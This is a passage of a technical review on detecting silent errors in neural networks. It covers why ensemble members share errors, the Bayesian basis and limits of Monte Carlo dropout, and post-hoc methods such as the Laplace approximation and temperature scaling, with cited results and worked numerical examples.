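The experiment used one problem and fairly short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless.

### Why separate training leaves errors in common

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply a model from this software research to neural networks. Its central quantity is the difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a program produced by a given method fails on input $x$. For an ensemble, the method is the training procedure and each random seed produces a new network. Two such networks fail independently on any one input, so both fail on $x$ with probability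 $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the product of the two error rates. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so networks that share only a training procedure will still fail together more often than that product.

Difficulty varies a great deal between inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 60,000 runs of one training procedure in which only 36.2 percent of the networks classified a particular test image correctly. If we picked five of these networks at random, all five would be wrong on this image about 11 percent of the time.

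Anything the members share can make an input difficult for all of them. They normally train on the same images, so if the training set contains no small, bright melanomas, no member learns what those look like. They also learn from the same labels. If the annotators consistently marked one kind of malignant lesion as benign, every member would learn to repeat the mistake with confidence. A shared architecture makes the same patterns easy or hard for every member to learn.

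Members can also learn the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere. Suppose most of the malignant lesions in a training set were photographed next to a ruler. Each member can reduce its training loss by learning to detect rulers, whatever its initial weights. All five may then classify a malignant lesion without a ruler as benign.

### How often trained networks err together

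Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and training images but different seeds. If both networks have error rate $\varepsilon$, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to $2\varepsilon$, depending on how much their errors overlap. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, the disagreement rate was close to $\varepsilon$ and usually a little below it.

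This implies that the networks' errors overlap heavily. The networks disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong alone on a share $a$ of inputs, then $2a$ can't exceed the disagreement rate, so $a$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$. At least half of each network's errors therefore fall on inputs that the other also gets wrong. If the networks had independent errors and a 10 percent error rate, that share would be one tenth.

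The same study also gives the best argument for using disagreement to detect errors. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement and error rates match on average if the votes of many training runs are calibrated, meaning that a class with 80 percent of the votes is right 80 percent of the time. If calibration were perfect, a class that received every vote would always be right, so a very large ensemble would make no unanimous errors. But real ensembles are only approximately calibrated, and distribution shift can make disagreement and error rates diverge. With pretrained networks, they diverged for three combinations of training and test images, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

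Networks with different architectures also share many errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if they had erred independently. If two classifiers each have the group's average error rate of 24.4 percent, the 85 percent figure means that both are wrong on about 17 percent of images, compared with 6 percent if their errors were independent.

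Two networks that are both wrong can still disagree if they choose different wrong labels, and that disagreement would flag the error. Language models often choose the same wrong label. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

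### When ensembles and networks get larger

Enlarging the members of an ensemble can make them agree more without removing the errors they share. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles, each averaging the predictions of $M$ networks. As $M$ grows, every average approaches the mean prediction over all the networks the training procedure could produce, so disagreement between the members vanishes. For example, if the probability of one class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across single networks, its standard deviation across averages of 12 networks is about 0.06.

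The networks inside each ensemble still disagree, because the total mutual information has two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{disagreement between ensembles} + \text{disagreement within them}.$$

Only the first part disappears, as the averages settle on one value whether or not it is correct.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect with small networks that fitted a curve to four data points. As the ensembles grew from 1 to 64 networks, they disagreed less with one another, even far from the data. In a second experiment, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into increasingly large groups, from 24 single networks to two ensembles of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell, and its AUROC for telling them from CIFAR-10 images slowly got worse.

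Kirsch suspects that a wide network may average over many internal sub-networks, so that an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. On handwritten digits, ensembles of ten networks had lower mutual information when the networks were wider, at about the same accuracy. Yet the wider ensembles were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, which shows that the level of disagreement can fall without making the ranking of inputs worse.

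Kirsch looked for hidden sub-networks by selecting ten different subsets of the weights in one wide network. Treated as an ensemble, these subsets recovered most of the mutual information of ten separately trained networks. This result is consistent with the presence of hidden sub-networks, but Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible. Splitting pretrained ImageNet networks into parts and rejecting the most uncertain images gave mixed results, so the approach is not yet a dependable way to find errors.

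### Near-identical members in graph networks

Ensemble members can agree closely even when the networks are not especially large. Graph neural networks process data made of linked nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule or the points on a road network, and each layer updates a node using information from its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members made nearly the same predictions on all eight.

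One task was to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The table gives the log loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution, and the typical error in the predicted speed. Lower is better for both. The constant forecast gives every point the same distribution, and the Gaussian process is a statistical model in which speeds vary smoothly along the roads.

| Method | Log loss | Typical error |
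|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant forecast, but it was so overconfident that its log loss was much worse. Its estimated uncertainty stayed low even far from the measured points.

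The other datasets had no such outright failure, but ensembling still helped little. In classification, it raised the typical probability assigned to the true answer by less than 1 percent, compared with about 20 percent in well-known image studies. In regression, the gain was usually about 5 percent, and most of it came from better point predictions. Using ten members made almost no difference, and the gains remained small under distribution shift.

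The members appear to have reached similar predictions through different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged those weights into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member.

They trace the agreement to the way graph networks smooth predictions between neighbours. Consider how far one member's predictions lie from the ensemble average. At nodes with training labels the difference is near zero, because every member fits the labels. If predictions also change little from one node to the next, the difference can't grow much in between. When the members fit the labels exactly, their variance $V$, added up over all nodes, satisfies

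$$V \le \frac{B - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

$B$ is an upper limit on the average roughness of the members' predictions, measured from the squared differences between neighbouring nodes. $E_{\min}$ is the least roughness possible for predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. When the predictions are smooth, $B$ is close to $E_{\min}$, so the members can't disagree much even where they are all wrong.

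The bound doesn't explain why the Bayesian network did better on the roads with the same kind of architecture. The study measured likelihood and calibration, not how well disagreement ranks errors. Even tiny disagreements could in principle rank errors correctly.

### Forcing members to disagree

Rewarding disagreement during training, an obvious remedy when members agree too much, often harms ensembles of large networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested four such rewards. The rewards improved 73 percent of 86 ensembles of small networks, but worsened 61 percent of 134 ensembles of large ones and made no significant difference to another 29 percent. An ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5 percent accurate on ImageNet with ordinary training and 70.2 percent accurate with a strong reward for disagreement.

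The reward backfires because a large network already gets most inputs right with high confidence. Suppose three members all give the correct class a probability of 0.98. They can disagree substantially only if at least one of them gives it a much lower probability. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to 0.85 and the ensemble disagrees on a correct prediction, which is a false alarm for a failure detector.

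Rewarding disagreement during training would ideally increase it only on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but Abe and colleagues point out that a method able to pick out those inputs would already be an error detector. They found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the inputs whose predictions gained the most diversity. Small networks have more to gain from the reward because they make more errors and are less confident in their correct answers.

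The study measured accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration, but not failure AUROC. It shows that forced disagreement can harm predictions. The extra false alarms are a likely consequence, but this still needs a direct test.

### Different architectures, training data and sensors

Members can also differ without a reward for disagreement, for example because they have different architectures. Rosales and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified 35 percent of ImageNet photographs with lines drawn over them, while a transformer of similar size classified 55 percent correctly. The transformer was therefore right and ResNet-50 wrong on at least 20 percent of the images, which is nearly a third of ResNet-50's errors.

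That is a real reduction in shared errors, but an operator could get much of the benefit by switching to the transformer. Abe and colleagues found a similar trade-off in more than 1,000 ensembles assembled from existing networks. Mixed architectures did slightly better than copies of one architecture when the members were equally good on average. Choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions.

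Changing the training data or the training objective reduces the overlap in errors further. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired a ResNet-50 with many other networks of similar accuracy and counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. The count was lowest when only the random seed differed. It rose with different training settings, then different architectures, then different objectives, and was highest when the second network was trained on a different large dataset.

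ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text, was the best partner for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 alone was 76.5 percent accurate and ALIGN 75.5 percent, but together they reached 83.4 percent. Networks trained on different data also had different strengths. A version of CLIP did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right, which helped make the averaged prediction correct.

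Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models from different developers on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to label each claim true or false from a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims labelled true for both models fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

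The formula for joint errors shows why the gain is small. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Even if their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent. A second model from another family can also have a higher error rate, which may cancel the benefit.

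Developers can also look for shared errors directly. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) describes a search for small changes to an input that make several members fail at once. Replacing the members most prone to these joint failures significantly improved the ensemble's accuracy on altered inputs. The search covers only small changes to inputs the developers already have, so it would not reveal errors on a type of lesion missing from their collection.

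A different sensor could help when every camera image lacks the necessary information. For example, fog may hide a pedestrian from all camera-based networks but leave a clear radar signal. Rosales and colleagues list combining cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as a complementary source of diversity. They did not test this combination or measure how many shared errors it would remove.

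Low confidence can still reveal some errors that models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that both language models accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe, which detected errors with an AUROC of 0.77. A detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors reached 0.82, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's.

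## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout obtains different predictions from one trained network, so it doesn't require training several. Because these predictions all come from the same trained weights, they are even more likely than those of a deep ensemble to share an error. Averaging them sometimes improves failure detection a little. Their spread, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, has been less successful at detecting failures.

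### Dropout in training and in use

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't recur elsewhere. At each training step, every unit in a chosen layer has a fixed probability, such as 0.2, of outputting zero. The remaining units must produce the right answer without the zeroed ones, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any single unit. In ordinary use, all units stay on, with the network's weights scaled down to compensate.

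Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random switching on:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run a new input through it $T$ times, switching off a fresh random selection of units each time.
3. Average and score the $T$ softmax outputs in the same way as those of ensemble members.

Another common score is the variation ratio, the share of passes whose top class differs from the final prediction. If the top class is "malignant" in seven of ten passes and "benign" in three, the variation ratio is 0.3.

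### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this procedure a Bayesian justification. It uses variational inference, which replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, $q(w)$. For a layer with trained weight matrix $M$ and dropout rate $p$, their family consists of random matrices

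$$W = M \cdot \text{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

Each column of $W$ is either the trained column or all zeros. Drawing $W$ from $q$ is therefore the same as applying dropout to that layer, as *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) points out.

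Finding the $q$ closest to the posterior means minimising

$$-\sum_{n} \int q(w) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\, dw \; + \; \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

The first term measures how badly the random networks fit the training data. Estimating its integral with one random draw per example gives the loss that dropout training already uses. The second term measures how much $q$ differs from the prior, and it reduces approximately to a penalty on large weights, which most training already includes. Ordinary dropout training therefore also fits $q$, and averaging over the $T$ passes approximates the Bayesian average over weights.

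Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the data, ordinary dropout confidently predicted a senseless value. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted a senseless value, but with a wide spread that indicated that the prediction was unreliable. The width of the spread depended on the activation function. For a network with tanh units, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible.

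Training adjusts $M$ to the data, but the user chooses the dropout rate $p$. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) states explicitly that the variational method does not fit $p$. The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is based on this fact.

### A spread that does not shrink with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average loss, which duplicates do not change. Osband and colleagues admit that this case is somewhat contrived, but the same problem occurs with new observations in a small linear example.

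Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, consider a network that takes no input and simply adds up $K$ weights, dropping each with probability $p$. It has to predict a quantity from noisy observations with average $\bar y$. The weights are interchangeable, so they all converge to the same value $w$. The output then has mean $wK(1-p)$ and variance $w^2Kp(1-p)$. The $w$ that minimises the expected squared error is $\bar y / (K(1-p)+p)$, which gives

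$$\text{variance} = \frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^{\,2}}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}.$$

This formula does not include the number of observations. The table compares the formula with a Bayesian estimate of the same quantity, for 500 weights, an average of 10 and observation noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Bayesian variance, which assumes a flat prior, is the noise variance divided by the number of observations.

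| Observations | Dropout, $p = 0.2$ | Dropout, $p = 0.5$ | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| 3,200 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.0003 |
| 320,000 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.000003 |

Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples the variance, but training on ten thousand times as much data does not change it. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 observations and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214 at these two rates, close to the values the formula gives. Under the formula, the variance also grows with the square of the predicted value, so it is four times as large for a prediction of 20 as for a prediction of 10, even when epistemic uncertainty is no higher. They found that the variance scales the same way in networks with several layers.

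The objection matters less for failure detection, because a spread that is ten times too wide on every input ranks errors as well as one of the right width. The spread should also carry some information, because the expected squared error is the variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction. Training therefore holds the variance down on the training inputs, but not directly on inputs far from them. The spread's scaling with the predicted value is a more serious problem for ranking, since it can make a larger prediction look less certain than a smaller one merely because of its size.

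### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect and that the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. One remedy is to try several rates and keep the one that best predicts held-out data, but this means training a large network many times. Their method learns a rate for each layer during training instead. It minimises the usual misfit plus a term that, for one layer, is proportional to

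$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p)\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $l$ sets the width of the prior and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the choice between on and off. That entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, so it pushes the rate towards one half. Dividing by $N$ weakens the push as the dataset grows, and the misfit then drives the rate down. Because training needs smooth changes, the method replaces the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1 that usually lies near one end.

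Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points along a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but Osband and colleagues reply that the method still doesn't guarantee how quickly or closely the result approaches exact Bayesian inference.

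Dropout layers with learned rates are still in use. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) puts 25 of them in a network that predicts the results of car-crash simulations, and runs the network 50 times on each test case.

*Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the dropout rate for each layer and each input after training, without labels. It estimates how much information dropout destroys in a layer, lowers the rate if that amount exceeds a limit and raises it otherwise. On medical images this improved calibration and concentrated the uncertainty along tissue boundaries, where segmentation is difficult. But the user chooses the limit, so the size of the spread still depends partly on a setting not fitted to the data.

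### Many samples from one solution

A learned rate changes how many units drop out, but every pass still uses the same trained weights with some of them set to zero. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) illustrates this with a ten-weight model. Dropout can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the model, and training the ten weights fixes all of them. Their positions in weight space follow from the design of dropout and do not reflect which other weight settings would have fitted the data.

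None of the 1,024 versions matched the true model, so the dropout distribution gave the truth a probability of zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in the method. A deep ensemble of five networks fails by the same standard, because it is also a finite set of points, but its training runs can each reach a separate solution. Gillis and Trappenberg report that methods whose members explore several low points of the loss consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, and they class Monte Carlo dropout as sampling from a single network.

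This limits the method's ability to detect silent failures. If the trained network has learned to classify small, bright lesions as benign, its thinned-out versions will probably do the same. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, dropout's mutual information on images of house numbers was less than half that of a deep ensemble.

### The number of passes and the placement of dropout layers

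Extra passes make the estimate steadier but add no new solutions. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes, averaging 20 passes gives a standard error of about 0.045, and averaging 100 gives 0.02. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) compared the uncertainty scores of two separately trained copies of a network. The scores tended to agree more as the number of passes rose from 10 to 100, and they agreed less when the copies' dropout rates differed more.

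The placement of the dropout layers also affects the spread. The spread scales most strongly with the predicted value when dropout comes just before the last layer, and Verdoja and Kyrki suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely. In one of their tests, the correct output was the same for every input, and the network learned weights of zero and a constant term equal to that output. Dropout does not affect the constant term, so the spread was zero.

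### Switching dropout on in a network trained without it

*A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes adding dropout only after training, with a rate chosen to fit labelled data. This would give any existing network an uncertainty score without retraining. However, such a network was not trained to work with missing units.

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the effect of adding dropout to regression networks at test time. High dropout rates damage the predictions, while low rates barely change them, so the spread of the predictions is far smaller than the actual errors. They therefore use a low rate and multiply every variance by one constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on validation data.

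On eight small datasets, networks with dropout added after training were on average more accurate than networks trained with it. These networks had only 50 or 100 hidden units, and training with dropout left them too little capacity to fit the data. Counting people in crowd photographs required a much larger network, whose errors grew exponentially with the dropout rate over the range used on the small datasets, so Ledda and colleagues restricted the rate to between 0.001 and 0.01. The rescaling greatly improved the log loss, but calibration remained poor in most cases until they adjusted the constant again.

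The rescaling corrects the size of the score but does not improve its ranking of errors. The study did not measure that ranking, but Ledda and colleagues did notice that places where the network wrongly detected people often had both a low predicted density and high uncertainty.

### Dropout as a runtime monitor

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested dropout as a monitor that rejects doubtful predictions while a system runs. They released Uncertainty Wizard, a library that adds dropout scores and ensembles to standard networks, and used it to compare single networks, dropout with up to 100 passes, and ensembles of up to 50 members on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They did not test ensembles on ImageNet, where they used eight pretrained networks that already contained dropout layers. Each test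 used clean and corrupted images, and they set the thresholds to reject 1, 5 or 10 percent of the correct predictions on clean validation images.

Using about 20 forward passes or ensemble members worked nearly as well as using many more. The variation ratio was an exception because it can take only a few values when there are few passes, so it is hard to set a precise threshold.

Weiss and Tonella ranked 11 pairings of method and score on the three tasks for which they trained the networks. The average rank (lower is better) was 5.1 for the MSP of a single network and between 5.8 and 6.4 for the four dropout scores. They conclude that ensembles were the best overall, but the result depends on the score, since ensembles averaged 3.9 with the variation ratio and between 6.2 and 7.8 with the other three scores.

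These ranks are weak evidence about error detection because they come from the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the accuracy on accepted inputs. If a classifier is right half the time, a perfect detector scores 0.67 by accepting half the inputs with 100 percent accuracy, but a system with no detector gets the same score by accepting all of them with 50 percent accuracy.

The networks were right on about half of the corrupted ImageNet images. With the strictest of the three thresholds, which rejected 10 percent of correct validation predictions, the results per 100 corrupted images were roughly as follows. The counts come from multiplying averages over the eight networks.

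| Score | Correct predictions accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, MSP | 40 | 14 |
| Dropout, averaged MSP | 40 | 12 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 40 | 13 |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 40 | 17 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 39 | 19 |

Averaging the dropout passes removed one or two silent errors per 100 images. Using mutual information as the confidence score resulted in five more silent errors per 100 images than using a single network's maximum softmax probability (MSP), and slightly fewer correct predictions were accepted. The dropout results in FD-Shifts follow the same pattern.

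Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, compared five-pass dropout with ensembles of five networks. Their AUROC measures how well each method detects images from a different dataset, not errors.

| Training images | Accuracy, dropout (%) | Accuracy, ensemble (%) | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 91.9 |
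| MiniImageNet | 64.7 | 70.5 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Blood cells | 98.4 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Tissue samples | 94.1 | 95.0 | 89.4 | 86.0 |

The ensembles were more accurate than dropout on all four datasets and better at detecting unfamiliar images on three. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues attribute dropout's weakness to the features it discards on every pass. Their method randomly changes each unit's response instead of setting it to zero.

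They also measured how closely uncertainty follows errors when a network labels every pixel of an image, and there the gap between dropout and the ensemble nearly disappeared. The correlation was 0.797 for dropout and 0.800 for the ensemble on aerial photographs of roads, and 0.806 and 0.817 on images of blood vessels in the eye. The ensemble also led on the other two datasets, by at most 0.013. Differences this small could come from the random seed, since the correlation for their own method had a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.018 across three seeds. Dropout and the ensemble both needed five passes per image, but the ensemble took five times as much computation to train.

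## Adding uncertainty to a network that is already trained

An ensemble needs several training runs, and Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout. Many users have only a single network trained without dropout, and some are not allowed to change it. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that locate other road users for self-driving cars. Once engineers have tuned such a detector to meet its safety requirements, its weights must stay fixed. Post-hoc methods add an uncertainty score to a finished network like this one. Several of them leave every prediction unchanged, but there is little evidence that they rank errors better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which the network already provides.

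### What each method needs

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) groups Bayesian methods by what they require from an existing classifier, in this case one that recognises faults in the electricity supply. The table applies the same grouping to a wider set of methods.

| Method | What it does | What it needs besides the weights | Original label |
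|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides all logits by one constant | Labelled validation data | Stays |
| Mahalanobis distance | Measures how far the features lie from each class | Labelled training data | Stays |
| Laplace approximation | Puts a Gaussian around the trained weights | Training data, usually validation data too | Averaging can change it |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Averages passes with random units off | Dropout in the original training | Averaging can change it |
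| SWAG | Fits a Gaussian to weights from several points in training | Saved checkpoints | Averaging can change it |
| Singular value ensemble | Fine-tunes several rescaled copies | Labelled data and more training | Can change |
| DDU, SNGP | Measure distance in features that training keeps spread out | Usually retraining | Can change |

Inserting dropout after training avoids the fourth row's requirement, at some cost in accuracy.

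### The Laplace approximation

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits MacKay with the first extensive study of the Laplace approximation for neural networks, in 1992. The method starts from the training loss. If a network minimises log loss plus a penalty on large weights, its total loss $L(w)$ equals the negative logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant. The trained weights $\hat w$ therefore sit at or near a peak of the posterior. The slope there is zero, so close to $\hat w$ the loss looks like a bowl:

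$$L(w) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat w)^\top H\,(w - \hat w).$$

The matrix of second derivatives, $H$, describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Taking the exponential of $-L$ turns the bowl into a Gaussian with centre $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, while a curvature of 4 gives 0.5 because the data constrain the weight less.

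The curvature has one part from the training data and one from the prior. For two classes, the usual approximation is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,J_i J_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$ and $J_i$ lists how strongly each weight moves its logit. The prior precision $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. An example with $p_i = 0.5$ gets a factor of 0.25 in the sum, and one with $p_i = 0.98$ gets only 0.02. A network that fits its training data with near certainty therefore leaves little curvature, and $\lambda$ determines much of the result.

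Suppose the data give a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in another. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 barely changes the variance in the first direction, from 0.0099 to 0.0091, but cuts the variance in the second from 1 to 0.1. The second direction is the one that matters for unfamiliar inputs, and its variance depends only on the user's choice of $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues keep the trained weights as the centre and choose $\lambda$ to balance good predictions on validation data against high entropy on a set of auxiliary inputs.

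The full matrix is far too large for most networks. Ten million weights would need 100 trillion entries. There are three common ways around this:

- The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and ignores all correlations. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which introduced a software package for the method, notes that MacKay advised against it, though later work found it usable in sufficiently deep networks.
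- The Kronecker-factored version treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs then needs about 524,000 entries instead of 69 billion.
- The last-layer version treats all earlier layers as fixed. With 512 features and ten classes, even the full matrix has only about 26 million entries.

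### A worked case with two classes

The Gaussian over weights has to become a statement about a prediction. One way is to draw weight settings at random, run the network with each and average, as with dropout. The other is to treat the logit as a straight-line function of the weights near $\hat w$. The logit for input $x$ then has a Gaussian distribution, with the original logit $z$ as its mean and variance

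$$s^2 = J(x)^\top H^{-1} J(x).$$

In the last-layer version, $J(x)$ is the feature vector, and the linear approximation is exact. The variance is large when the features point in a direction that few training examples covered.

Averaging the probability over this distribution has no exact formula, but the probit approximation comes close:

$$\bar p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

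A lesion with a logit of 4 for "malignant" has a predicted probability of 0.98. If the logit variance is 20, dividing the logit by √(1 + 20π/8) ≈ 2.98 shrinks it to 1.34 and lowers the probability to about 0.79. The table also includes a second lesion, B, with a logit of 2.

| Lesion | Logit | Original confidence | Logit variance | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.98 | 20 | 0.79 |
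| B, same variance as A | 2 | 0.88 | 20 | 0.66 |
| B, smaller variance | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.84 |

If both variances are 20, the approximation divides every logit by 2.98, and A stays ahead of B. The ranking of inputs doesn't change, so failure AUROC and AURC don't either. Only a difference in variance can move B above A. A paper that shows that a Laplace approximation lowers confidence has therefore not shown that it improves error detection.

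The variance does help with one known fault, overconfidence far from the training data. There, the logits of networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, can keep growing and push confidence towards 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone can fix this. If the features of lesion A grow tenfold, its logit rises to 40, but the variance rises a hundredfold to 2,000. The averaged confidence is then 0.81, while the original network would give almost 1.

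A malignant lesion with the same features as a benign one gets no such correction, because the last-layer version assigns both the same logit and variance.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$, has the same effect as a Laplace approximation with equal variances. The user fits $T$ on labelled validation data. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of language models that can abstain, usually used 300 questions for this, tried 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50, and kept the one with the lowest log loss. Scaling never changes the predicted label, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits.

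Temperature scaling can greatly reduce a trained network's calibration error. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* reports a test in which an evidential network classified photographs of flowers with 80.4 percent accuracy but a calibration error of 71.9 percent. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 4.8 percent without changing the accuracy.

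Temperature scaling hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence. Two inputs can swap places only when there are three or more classes, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the condition for a swap and concludes that very few inputs meet it. Cattelan and Silva get better results by choosing $T$ for the lowest AURC instead of the lowest log loss. $T$ has no effect on scores computed from the raw logits, such as the maximum logit or the gap between the top two.

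More flexible calibration can worsen the ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites a study in which methods that rescale each class separately consistently lowered AUROC.

A scaling factor that depends on the input can reorder predictions freely. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that uses the frozen network's last hidden features to transform the logits differently for each input. The transformed logits serve as the evidence counts of a Dirichlet distribution. The transformation is necessary because ordinary training does not determine the total amount of evidence. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but would raise all the counts.

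Chun and colleagues report that their method preserves accuracy and estimates uncertainty better than other post-hoc methods on images and question answering. Individual predictions can still change, because a separate factor for each class can turn logits of (2, 1) into (2, 3), which switches the predicted class from the first to the second.

### When averaging changes the answer

The linearized Laplace approximation keeps the mean logits equal to the original network's logits, but the averaged probabilities differ from the original ones. Two 2026 papers that appear to disagree about whether Laplace preserves the original prediction can therefore both be right. Zhang and colleagues present the linearized version as truly post-hoc because its mean output equals the original output. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, list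 Laplace among the methods that do not preserve the original prediction.

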